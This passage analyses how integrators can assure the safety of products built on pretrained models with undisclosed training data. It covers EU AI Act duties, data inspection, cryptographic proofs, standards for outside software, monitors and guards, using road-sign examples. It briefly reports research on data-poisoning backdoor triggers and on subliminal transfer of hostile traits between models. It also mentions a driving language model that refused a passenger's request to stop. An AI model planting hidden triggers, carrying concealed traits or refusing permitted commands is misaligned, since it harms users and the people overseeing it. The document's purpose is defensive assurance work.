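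Article 25(4) does not define what information is "necessary". The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. Suppliers and integrators have made comparable agreements under older safety standards, but in those cases the supplier usually has the information the integrator needs, whereas the provider of an image model may never have counted how many of its training photographs show fog.

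The integrator can write a counting program for the provider to run on the pretraining images. The provider then returns only the totals, such as the number of stop signs at each level of rain. The integrator can also ask which public test sets the provider kept out of training, and whether another model produced any of the images or labels. All of this depends on the provider's honesty and care. A false answer might entitle the integrator to compensation, but a car using the model may already have missed a stop sign by then.

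### Article 10 and the integrator that fine-tunes

Such an agreement would help an integrator meet the data duties in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also record where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled it, and what gaps remain.

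The article covers relevance, accuracy and completeness from AMLAS in some form. It covers balance only if balance counts as one of the "appropriate statistical properties" it also requires. The Act requires representativeness instead, which usually conflicts with balance.

Article 10(6) limits these duties to the testing data where the developers of a high-risk system use no techniques that involve training AI models. This would suit an integrator well, since test data are what it controls best, but an integrator that fine-tunes almost certainly cannot use the paragraph, because fine-tuning is training. *Data Governance*, a non-binding guide to the Act, applies the paragraph to rule-based systems and to existing models that need no further training or parameter changes, neither of which describes a fine-tuned model.

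An integrator that only writes prompts fits this description, and on this reading has to account only for its test data. An authority could object that the system still uses training techniques, because someone trained the model. If the guide is right, though, integrators have a legal reason not to fine-tune, even where a few thousand good images of British signs would make the product safer.

An integrator that does fine-tune faces the same ambiguity in Article 10 as in the AMLAS definition of development data. The article covers training data sets "whenever such data sets are used" without specifying by whom. On a narrow reading, the integrator is responsible only for its own 2,000 images. A wide reading adds the provider's web photographs. Article 10 makes the wide reading somewhat easier to satisfy by allowing a combination of data sets to have the required properties even if no single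 set does. The integrator could argue that its images supply what the provider's lack, but to do so properly it would have to know what is missing from the provider's data.

A European standard may eventually settle the point. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) lists the sections of the draft as of June 2025, which cover raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and the independence of test data. None of the headings mentions pretrained models.

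None of this directly binds the maker of a road-sign detector, because motor vehicles belong to Section B of the Act's Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025). Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Articles 10 and 25 are not among them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The European Commission's *Article 109* does require the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts certain later rules on vehicles. Those requirements include Article 10 but not the supplier duty in Article 25(4), so a car maker may one day have to account for its data without a matching right to the provider's help. Both articles apply to high-risk systems in medical devices, which are in Section A.

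The table combines dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the transitional rule for older models in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53, for older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
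| Articles 10 and 25, for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 25, for products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the last two dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the standards were late.

### Inspection under confidentiality

A provider that won't show its data to customers might show it to an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The integrator would give the inspector DR1 to DR5 and receive the findings, but not the images.

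In 2024, lawyers and experts for newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright searched its training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. They reported spending more than 150 hours on the search in about three weeks. Their job was easier than a safety inspector's because they were looking for copies of articles they already had.

Inspection works best for checking accuracy. If the inspector checks 2,995 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the inspector can use the zero-failure formula to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong, whatever the size of the data set. But random samples are of little use for checking completeness. If one photograph in a million shows a stop sign in fog, a sample of 2,995 has about a 0.3% chance of including one. The inspector has to search for such photographs, which means relying on software to recognise them.

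Rare harmful material is just as hard to find. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in language models by adding 250 documents to the pretraining data. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, and it worked at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An inspector who read a random million documents out of a billion would have a 78% chance of seeing none of the 250.

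### Searching published data

Some providers let anyone inspect their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the training data of OLMo 3 with the model in November 2025. Pretraining OLMo 3 used about six trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the scripts for rebuilding the data.

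Both are language models, so they are candidates for a car that takes spoken commands, but not for the sign detector. Searching data on this scale is no longer difficult. In 2024, Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, an index that can count how often any phrase occurs in five trillion tokens in a fraction of a second. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. If the model in the Talk2Drive trial had been OLMo, the integrator could have searched the training data for the sentence in which the model refused to stop, and perhaps found the examples that taught it to refuse.

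That would help to explain a known failure. A coverage analysis is harder, because it needs a grid, and web text has no obvious dimensions that correspond to driving. Counting the phrase "pull over", for example, reveals little about whether the model understands a nervous passenger on a motorway, because the phrase also appears in police reports and in advice on putting on a jumper. The integrator could have another language model sort a sample of passages by meaning, but would then have to show that the second model sorts them correctly.

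Weather is at least visible in images, so software can search for it. Suppose an integrator starts from a model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2.3 billion captioned web images. Software that checks 1,000 images a second on one graphics processor would search the collection in 27 days, or in one day on 27 processors. If one image in a million shows a stop sign in heavy rain, and the software finds them all but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other images, it would return 2,300 genuine images and 2.3 million false ones. People could sort them in about 3,200 hours at five seconds each.

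A large car maker could afford that for a handful of conditions it is worried about, but not for 74,304 cells. The filter is also a learned component, so it may miss the images that are hard for the detector.

LAION distributed links and captions, not images, and many of the links no longer work. It withdrew its main collection in December 2023, after researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. An integrator may therefore be unable to obtain the exact data a model was trained on, even when those data are public.

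Even when a provider publishes its training data, the model may include weights trained on data that was never published. The Allen Institute released the data for Molmo, a model that takes images and text, but the first version processed images with weights from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never released.

The easiest case is COCO, an older and much smaller public dataset that many detectors are first trained on. It has about 118,000 labelled photographs, and "stop sign" is one of its 80 classes. Fewer than 2,000 of the photographs contain a stop sign. A small team could label all of those for weather, light and damage in a few days, and would then know which of these conditions this stage of training had included.

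### Proofs about data that stay secret

An integrator that has searched the published data still takes the provider's word that the model learned from those data and no others. Cryptographers are working on methods that would remove the need for that trust and also keep the data secret. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. For a pretrained image model, the provider would:

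1. publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the data set, so that it could not swap the data later without being caught
2. prove a statement about the data behind the fingerprint, for instance that at least 50 images have the labels "stop sign" and "heavy rain"
3. prove that training on those data by a stated procedure produces the weights it supplied.

The second step suits completeness and balance, which can be checked by counting. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu et al., 2024) describes a version of it that combines cryptography with a statistical test, which needs less computation and infers the make-up of the training data from the model. Such a proof covers only the labels and would succeed even if every "heavy rain" label were wrong, so someone still has to look at a sample of the images. An inspector could do that once and sign the fingerprint,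 and every later customer could then rely on the proofs.

The third step takes the most computation. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported testing a system called Kaizen on an image network with 10 million parameters. A proof was 1.63 megabytes and took the checker only 130 milliseconds to verify, but the provider's work took 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. One pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs has about 80,000 such steps, which would take more than two years at that rate, and training normally needs dozens of passes.

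Another system from about the same time, zkDL by Sun and colleagues, took less than a second to prove each training step of 64 examples, for a simpler eight-layer network of similar size. At one second per step, proving a pass through ImageNet would take under six hours. Proofs for a small detector could therefore become practical, but the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, 7,000 times as many as either network.

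Methods that need less computation require more trust. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that the provider save copies of the model during training and let a verifier check them against the data. For a short time after training on a batch, a model fits those examples unusually well, so the verifier can test whether a particular batch was used at that point. However, the verifier has to see the data and could easily miss a few hundred extra documents. Alternatively, the provider can run the counting program on a processor that signs a record of what it ran and on which data. This takes little more computation than an ordinary run, but the integrator has to trust the chip's maker.

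Integrators can try to test for training data without the provider's help, but this works badly for language models. Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several methods of detecting whether a text was in the pretraining data of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings the methods did barely better than guessing.

### What inspecting the data can miss

Even complete disclosure doesn't show that the data requirements were derived from the system's hazards. For example, a provider can prove that its collection contains 50 stop signs in heavy rain, but not that anyone worked out from the car's hazards that 50 was the right number.

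There is also evidence that a model can learn a trait that no inspector would find in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In a more worrying version, the first model had become hostile after training on insecure code. The second model gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

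The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting points. The mathematics suggests why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training moves the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, its output changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the second model takes one small step towards imitating that output, its own weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is:

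Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

Whatever the input is about, imitation does not move the imitating model away from the model it copies, and usually moves it closer. The result covers a single small training step, but Cloud and colleagues saw the same thing in full training runs. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy by imitating another network's responses to random noise, even though the outputs it imitated did not stand for digits.

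Ordinary photographs with labels drawn by people do not carry this risk, because no model produced them. But many providers now have one model write or label the training data for the next. For example, a provider might use an older detector that misses road signs in snow to label a million photographs taken on clear days. If a new detector starts from the same initial weights as the older one did and learns to match its confidence scores, it might inherit the weakness even though none of the photographs show snow. This example extrapolates to road signs from results on language models and a small digit classifier. An integrator could test for the weakness with its own snowy images.

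The origin of this kind of data may be more informative than its content. A provider could let an inspector read every number list and still reveal nothing. With one line of documentation naming the model that wrote the lists and the weights it started from, the integrator would know where to look. Annex XII already requires providers to describe the provenance of their data, and an integrator can ask for that line in its contract.

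## Treating the model as software of unknown quality and guarding it

Engineers were using software whose development they could not inspect long before there were pretrained image models. A company might buy an operating system or a communications library without seeing the supplier's design records. It could look for other evidence that the software was good enough, or it could design the rest of the product so that a software failure would not hurt anyone. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend the second approach for products that contain AI, and note that it closely resembles older methods for commercial off-the-shelf software. This approach requires nothing from the model's provider, but the product must have other parts that can prevent harm when the model fails.

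### Older rules for bought-in software

Safety standards have several rules for software that comes from outside the project.

| Rule | Products | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, software of unknown provenance (SOUP) | Medical devices | A named version, a statement of what the software has to do, an analysis of how its failure could cause harm, and a check of the supplier's published fault lists |
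| ISO 26262, qualification of software components | Cars | A specification, tests that cover it, and no later changes |
| ISO 26262, proven in use | Cars | A long record of comparable use without a safety-related incident |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Industrial equipment in general | A restricted and specified function, and a documented record of one configuration in similar conditions |
| DO-178C, product service history | Aircraft | Controlled versions, reliable problem reports and a relevant operating environment |
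| ISO 26262, safety element out of context | Cars | Assumptions that the supplier states and the integrator checks |

A car maker can't use the ISO 26262 rules to avoid ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the AI model itself. But the rules show what assessors have come to expect when they can't see how a component was made. A pretrained model meets some of the rules' conditions much better than others.

For an integrator that has the weights, a fixed version is the easiest condition to meet, but one that uses the model through an interface has to secure it by contract. Fine-tuning produces a new version, so any qualification has to start after the last round of training.

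A written specification is harder to provide. The integrator can write down what it needs from the detector, as in MLR1 and MLR2, and this is roughly what IEC 62304 requires of a device manufacturer. But IEC 61508 also requires a safety manual that describes the component precisely enough for someone to assess it, and ISO 26262 requires tests that cover the component's requirements in normal operation and in failure. Most of the detail needed for these is in the training examples, which the integrator cannot see and the provider would struggle to put into words.

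Past use is the hardest condition to meet. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. At ASIL D, a proven-in-use argument requires about 1.2 billion hours of use without a safety-related incident, which is enough to support, with 70% confidence, a rate below one incident per billion hours. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, three million cars would take a year to accumulate those hours. ASIL A requires about 12 million hours, which 30,000 cars would accumulate in a year.

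A popular image model may have run for longer than that in total, but most of its users were probably sorting photographs or searching shop catalogues, and nobody counted the stop signs it missed. Fine-tuning also produces a new detector with no history of use. The truck's network from the AMLAS example would come closest to having a useful record if the truck maker had kept good records of missed signs, but even those would describe a different vehicle and the weights before retraining.

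Under the rule on elements out of context, the supplier states its assumptions, such as where the car maker will mount a camera, and the car maker checks that they hold. The provider of a general image model usually states no such assumptions. An integrator could write some itself, such as a minimum image resolution, and test the detector at each limit, but it would have no assurance from the provider that the list was complete.

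IEC 62304 is the best fit because its definition of SOUP (software of unknown provenance) includes software that is generally available and was not developed for the medical device, which describes most pretrained models. The standard requires the manufacturer to treat a failure of the software as a possible cause of harm and to control the risk, but not to reconstruct the missing development records. The requirement to check a list of the software's known faults is hard to meet, because few model providers publish one.

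### What regulators say about reused models

The second issue of the concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European aviation regulator, was published in March 2024 and covers models that a company buys or downloads already trained. EASA wants the applicant (here, the integrator) to begin with an impact assessment. The applicant compares the existing model's intended behaviour, operational design domain (ODD) and performance with what the new product needs, and checks whether adequate technical documentation is available.

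The remaining work depends on whether the applicant trains the model further.

| | Model used as supplied | Model fine-tuned by the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Data to prepare | A test set only | Data sets for training and testing |
| Most objectives on how the model was trained | Credit from the supplier's documentation, if it is good enough | Apply to the applicant's own training |
| Analysis of the original model's functions | Required | Required |

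EASA does not ask an applicant to show that a bought-in model's training data meet the applicant's data requirements. But if the supplier's documentation is inadequate, the applicant must meet the training objectives itself. An integrator cannot repeat the provider's training, so a poor model card could block an approval.

EASA also wants the applicant to deactivate any model functions that the product does not use. This is easy for a detector with 80 classes when the car needs only one, because ordinary code can discard the other 79. It is much harder for a language model, because the weights that allow it to write poetry also help it interpret "pull over". The integrator would have to block unwanted outputs instead of removing the ability to produce them.

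The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes its objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07), which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes them as a generic framework that a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. A proposed third issue of the concept paper followed in June 2026, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

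EASA (2026) sets out a principle that suits integrators well in a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities. The principle covers AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

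The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks more about pretraining. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers specify the data set behind any pretrained model they used and explain how they obtained the model. A manufacturer that downloaded weights with undisclosed training data could explain only how it obtained the model. The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, revised in 2023, recommends an audit of the supplier's development methods for the riskiest uses. Under this guidance, software that cannot be audited may be unsuitable if a serious risk remains after other measures.

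Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the consultancy Adelard, but the report is not the regulator's own policy. It describes pretrained models as third-party components that often lack provenance for their code or training data and could contain accidental or malicious backdoors. It accepts that using one may still be reasonable, particularly in lower-hazard applications where building a bespoke model would take disproportionate effort. But it says that enough detail about the training data and the ODD should be available to show that the data are relevant. An integrator with no description of the data could not meet that condition.

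British nuclear practice justifies computer systems both by excellence in production, from the specification to the commissioned system, and by independent checks that the system is fit for its purpose. An integrator has very little evidence of how the provider produced the model, so the justification would have to rely more on the independent checks. Adelard doubts that testing alone would be enough, because a model's output can change abruptly between two inputs that testers have tried. It therefore expects most of the justification to concern the system around the model.

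### Moving the safety claim off the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. Engineers place as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler parts, some of them conventional and highly assured, that guard against its failures. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers instead try to gain confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning and testing. An AMLAS-style data argument belongs mostly to the trustworthiness perspective. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and a safety case's position on it depends on how much the case relies on the model's own good behaviour.

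They argue that very high confidence in a system requires both tests and a near-complete understanding of how it works, and that nobody has this understanding of a model whose behaviour was developed by experiment on examples. This reason for distrust has little to do with who owns the data. By this reasoning, the developers of the road-sign detector should also guard it, even though they can open every image. An integrator who cannot see the pretraining data lacks evidence that a pure dependability argument would not have used.

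They describe a system as being in one of four states: working, in error, failed safely or failed unsafely. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car's record of its surroundings contains an error, but nothing dangerous has happened yet. Fault tolerance means correcting the error before the system fails, perhaps with information from another source. If that doesn't work, failure management is meant to make the failure safe, as when a faulty train stops.

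Guarding the model lets the integrator make a weaker claim about it. Suppose the vehicle must miss no more than one stop sign in a million. Supporting that claim for the detector alone would take about 150,000 hours of driving. If other parts of the vehicle dealt with 999 of every 1,000 misses, the detector would need to miss no more than one sign in 1,000. The integrator could support that claim with about 150 hours of driving and no access to the training data.

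Adelard lists three claims that a safety case could make about an AI component's failures:

- The system tolerates them, because no output of the component can lead to a hazard.
- They could cause a hazard, but other parts or people prevent it.
- They could cause a hazard, but using the component prevents more serious ones.

A system that tolerates any model output can be safe even if the model is useless. For example, if a controller caps every output at a harmless value, the system would also be safe with a random number generator in place of the model. The integrator still has to show that using the model is better than using something simpler.

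The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument puts these claims into a whole safety case. Besides modules for individual models, it has a system safety argument, in which the integrator sets out the hazards and justifies controls such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. York's method for this part is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a system-level companion to AMLAS. An integrator with little evidence for the model's module can therefore show an assessor which controls have to compensate.

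Another module covers ethics, because protecting people from one harm can disadvantage them in another way. For example, a camera that checks whether the driver is ready to take over also records the driver. Habli and colleagues want affected people to be able to examine such trade-offs. They also acknowledge critics who say there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

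AMLAS includes guards in its sixth stage, deployment. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to test the model once it is part of the system, to design the system to tolerate the model's wrong outputs, to log erroneous behaviour, and to monitor in service whether their assumptions about the system and its environment still hold. An integrator can do all of this without the pretraining data. However, AMLAS presents these measures as an addition to the data argument, not a replacement for it.

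### Limits and monitors for the road-sign detector

Adelard classifies monitors by what they monitor. An environment monitor checks that the system is in the conditions its designers intended. A health monitor checks the model's internal state for signs of uncertainty, and a behaviour monitor compares the model's outputs with fixed limits.

Conventional code can check many of the detector's outputs. If a box implies that a stop sign is five metres wide, the code can reject it. The code can also reject a sign that seems to jump from 80 to 20 metres away in a thirtieth of a second, and require a sign to appear in several frames before the car brakes. None of these checks depends on how the provider trained the model.

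Limits on outputs work only for signs that the detector reports. When the detector misses a sign, there is no box to check, and the output is the same as for a road with no sign. The limits can therefore reduce unnecessary braking but cannot protect against a missed stop sign.

A health monitor that relies on the confidence score the detector attaches to each box may not catch the detector's errors, because the same weights produce both the score and the box. If a model has learned from ski-slope photographs that snow and stop signs do not go together, it may give a snowy stop sign a very low score, with no indication that the score is unreliable. Adelard warns that a model's confidence value is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

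Behaviour limits are more useful for the closed language model in the Talk2Drive trial. Because the model only selects scripts, conventional code can block a lane change when the car's other sensors detect a vehicle alongside, and can cap any increase in speed. These checks can't catch the refusal to stop, because it gives the code no command to inspect. For that, the designers could give passengers a stop button that bypasses the model.

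Some limits can be enforced using location alone. The wildfire detector is unsuitable for urban areas, so its operator could use a map to discard any detections within city boundaries.

### A map as a second channel

A map of known stop signs gives the car a source of information that does not depend on the camera. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 1,000 completely, and the map lacks one in 200 because someone installed or moved the sign after the last survey. The car stops if either source indicates a sign. If the failures are independent, the chance that the car gets no warning is:

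0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005

That is one sign in 200,000. At 20 stop signs an hour, it would happen about once in 10,000 hours of driving.

Independence is a strong assumption. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is unlikely to be on the map, and it may also be dirty, low to the ground or half hidden by a barrier, which makes it harder to detect. Let p be the detector's miss rate, and let β be the share of its misses with a cause that also defeats the map. For its other misses, let q be the chance that the map happens to lack the sign. The joint miss rate is then:

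p × (β + (1 − β)q)

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.005, this gives:

| Share of detector misses with a common cause (β) | Signs missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 67,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,600 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

If 10% of the detector's misses have a common cause, the joint miss rate is about 21 times as high as the independent calculation suggests. Buying a better map for the other signs would hardly help, because the joint rate cannot fall below p × β. Even if q were zero, the car would miss one sign in 10,000.

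Hidden training data make β harder to estimate. Many map makers find signs by running a detector on pictures taken from survey vehicles. If the map maker's detector and the car's detector both started from the same pretrained model, they may have trouble with the same signs, and the map would then lack the signs the car most needs from it. The integrator could avoid this by using a map based on a highway authority's records of where it put up signs. The integrator should also check how the car locates itself on the map, because if it uses the same camera for this, a dirty lens could make both channels fail.

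Measuring β by testing would bring back the heavy testing burden that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Suppose the target is one miss in a million, and each channel misses one sign in 1,000. Independent channels would meet the target, but if just 0.1% of the detector's misses had a common cause, the joint rate would double. To show with 95% confidence that the common-cause share is below 0.1%, the integrator would need to observe about 2,995 detector misses, none of them with a common cause. That would take about three million signs, or 150,000 hours of driving, which is as much testing as a direct claim of one in a million would need.

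The integrator therefore has to justify independence mainly by how the two channels work. Targeted tests can help. For instance, the integrator can place unmapped temporary signs on a closed road and measure how often the detector misses them. Such tests can reveal a common cause but cannot show that there are no others.

The rule for combining the channels also matters. If the car stops whenever either channel indicates a sign, it will also stop for signs removed since the survey, and a driver behind may not expect it. If it stops only when both do, it will make fewer unnecessary stops but miss about six signs in 1,000, which is worse than the detector alone. A compromise is to slow down when the channels disagree, so that the camera gets more frames of the junction and the car needs less distance to stop.

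### Recognising unfamiliar inputs without the training data

A monitor that warned of images unlike anything the detector had learned from would be especially useful to an integrator, because those are the images on which the detector's behaviour is least predictable. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. In its simplest form, the monitor estimates how probable an image x would be among the training images and raises an alarm if the probability is too low:

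p_train(x) < t

where t is a threshold. Many methods instead measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images. In both cases, the training data provide the reference, so an integrator without them does not know what the monitor should count as familiar.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022) calls for a system in which "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". The earlier version compared operational inputs with the training, test and verification data, and the working group changed the wording so that it would also suit reinforcement learning. An integrator has its own test and verification data, so under the old wording it had at least some of the data needed for the comparison. The new wording refers only to the training inputs, most of which the integrator has never seen. However, the system does not necessarily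 have to recognise unfamiliar inputs to meet the objective, because it only has to tolerate them. For example, a car that can cope with any missed sign can cope when the detector misses one because the image was unfamiliar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD) from conditions inside it that the model has not learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it if the training data included only a few images of it. According to the paper, a model can also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose, even when the data were adequate.

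An integrator can define the limits of the ODD without any training data. A rain sensor, a light meter, a clock and the car's position can show whether the car is still within those limits. But people usually describe an ODD in broad terms, and software may be unable to judge from an image whether "moderate fog" has become "heavy fog". Adelard suggests choosing a narrower ODD that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by installing more lights. Changing the surroundings is more practical at a nuclear site, where the operator can install lights wherever a robot works, than on public roads, which a car maker doesn't control.

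An ODD monitor still cannot detect conditions inside the ODD that the model has not learned. An integrator that cannot count the training images has to find these conditions by testing, and can then exclude from the ODD any in which the detector does badly. It could go further and allow only conditions it has tested thoroughly, but Adelard notes that this would remove much of the reason for using AI, which is its ability to handle cases nobody listed.

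The monitor could instead use the fine-tuning images as its reference. It would then flag snow if those images contained none. This errs on the side of caution, since the pretrained model may have learned to handle snow well, and the car would slow down unnecessarily. The monitor could also miss a problem inherited from pretraining, such as a sensitivity to yellow lights. An image of a clear day with a yellow light beside the sign may closely resemble the fine-tuning images overall, so the monitor would treat it as familiar.

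Large pretrained models also make these monitors hard to evaluate. As the York reviewers note, the model may already have been trained on the images that testers choose as unfamiliar. A good result could then mean only that the monitor can tell two familiar data sets apart. A better test would use new photographs of conditions that the provider could not have seen, such as a sign design introduced after training ended.

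An integrator with the weights can monitor the model's internal activity instead of comparing images with a data set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and Schlichting (2026) trained a network to find runway key points in images. They broke down its internal representation of each part of an image into simpler, interpretable components, separating content from style. Their monitor uses this representation to detect when an input is outside the model's scope. An integrator could try this method on its own road images. But Valentin and colleagues trained their model on a known set of runway images, so they did not test the method on a model with hidden pretraining data.

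Even a good monitor produces many false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose one junction in 10,000 has unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor recognises 95% of these but also raises an alarm at 1% of ordinary junctions. It would give about 105 false alarms for every correct one. This might be acceptable if the car only slowed down each time, but a driver who had to take over each time would soon stop treating the alarms as serious. Adelard advises engineers not to rely heavily on such monitors at present, and to examine in the hazard analysis what would happen if one failed.

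### Where guarding fails

Guarding works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Adelard gives the example of a model that proposes designs and conventional software that evaluates each one before anyone builds it. The model could be useful even if most of its designs were bad. Stop-sign detection has no equivalent check, because any conventional program that could reliably tell whether the detector had missed a sign could replace the detector.

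The neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, take a handful of numbers such as distance and speed, so engineers could specify exactly what a safe output would be. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten such properties of early versions of the networks. Nobody has a comparable formula for the pixels of a stop sign, so an integrator cannot prove that the detector finds every sign or build a simple guard that recognises the ones it missed.

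Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this limit. A guard for a self-driving car often has to perceive other vehicles or signs, which usually requires machine learning. They suggest guarding the guard with something simpler or different, and repeating this until the last layer is conventional. If the integrator uses a second pretrained model as the guard, the questions about hidden data apply to that model too. Adding guards helps little until one of them is something engineers can fully understand, such as a limit on the car's speed near junctions.

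A guard may also prevent collisions but still allow the wrong action. Suppose a passenger says, "Don't stop here, someone is following me," and the language model selects the script for stopping. The road is clear and the car stops smoothly, so every check on speed and distance passes. Conventional code cannot detect the mistake because it would have to understand the sentence. The integrator therefore still needs evidence about the language model itself, but has little of it.

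Even when a guard detects a failure, the vehicle needs something safe to do next. A train can usually stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Designers can sometimes build in a fallback, for example by giving a car enough independent sensing to reach the hard shoulder without the main system. That costs money, and the fallback must not depend on the model that has failed.

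Adelard expects the fallback will often be a person, because a conventional system can seldom take over a task that needed AI. That person has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. If a driver needs ten seconds to put down a book and look at the road, a car that was 80 metres from a junction at 30 mph will already be in it. EASA likewise says in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

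If an integrator has no independent way to catch a missed stop sign, and no safe response when it suspects one, it can still change the product. It could limit the car to roads with a current map, have the car approach every junction slowly enough to stop for crossing traffic, or leave the driver in charge of stop signs.
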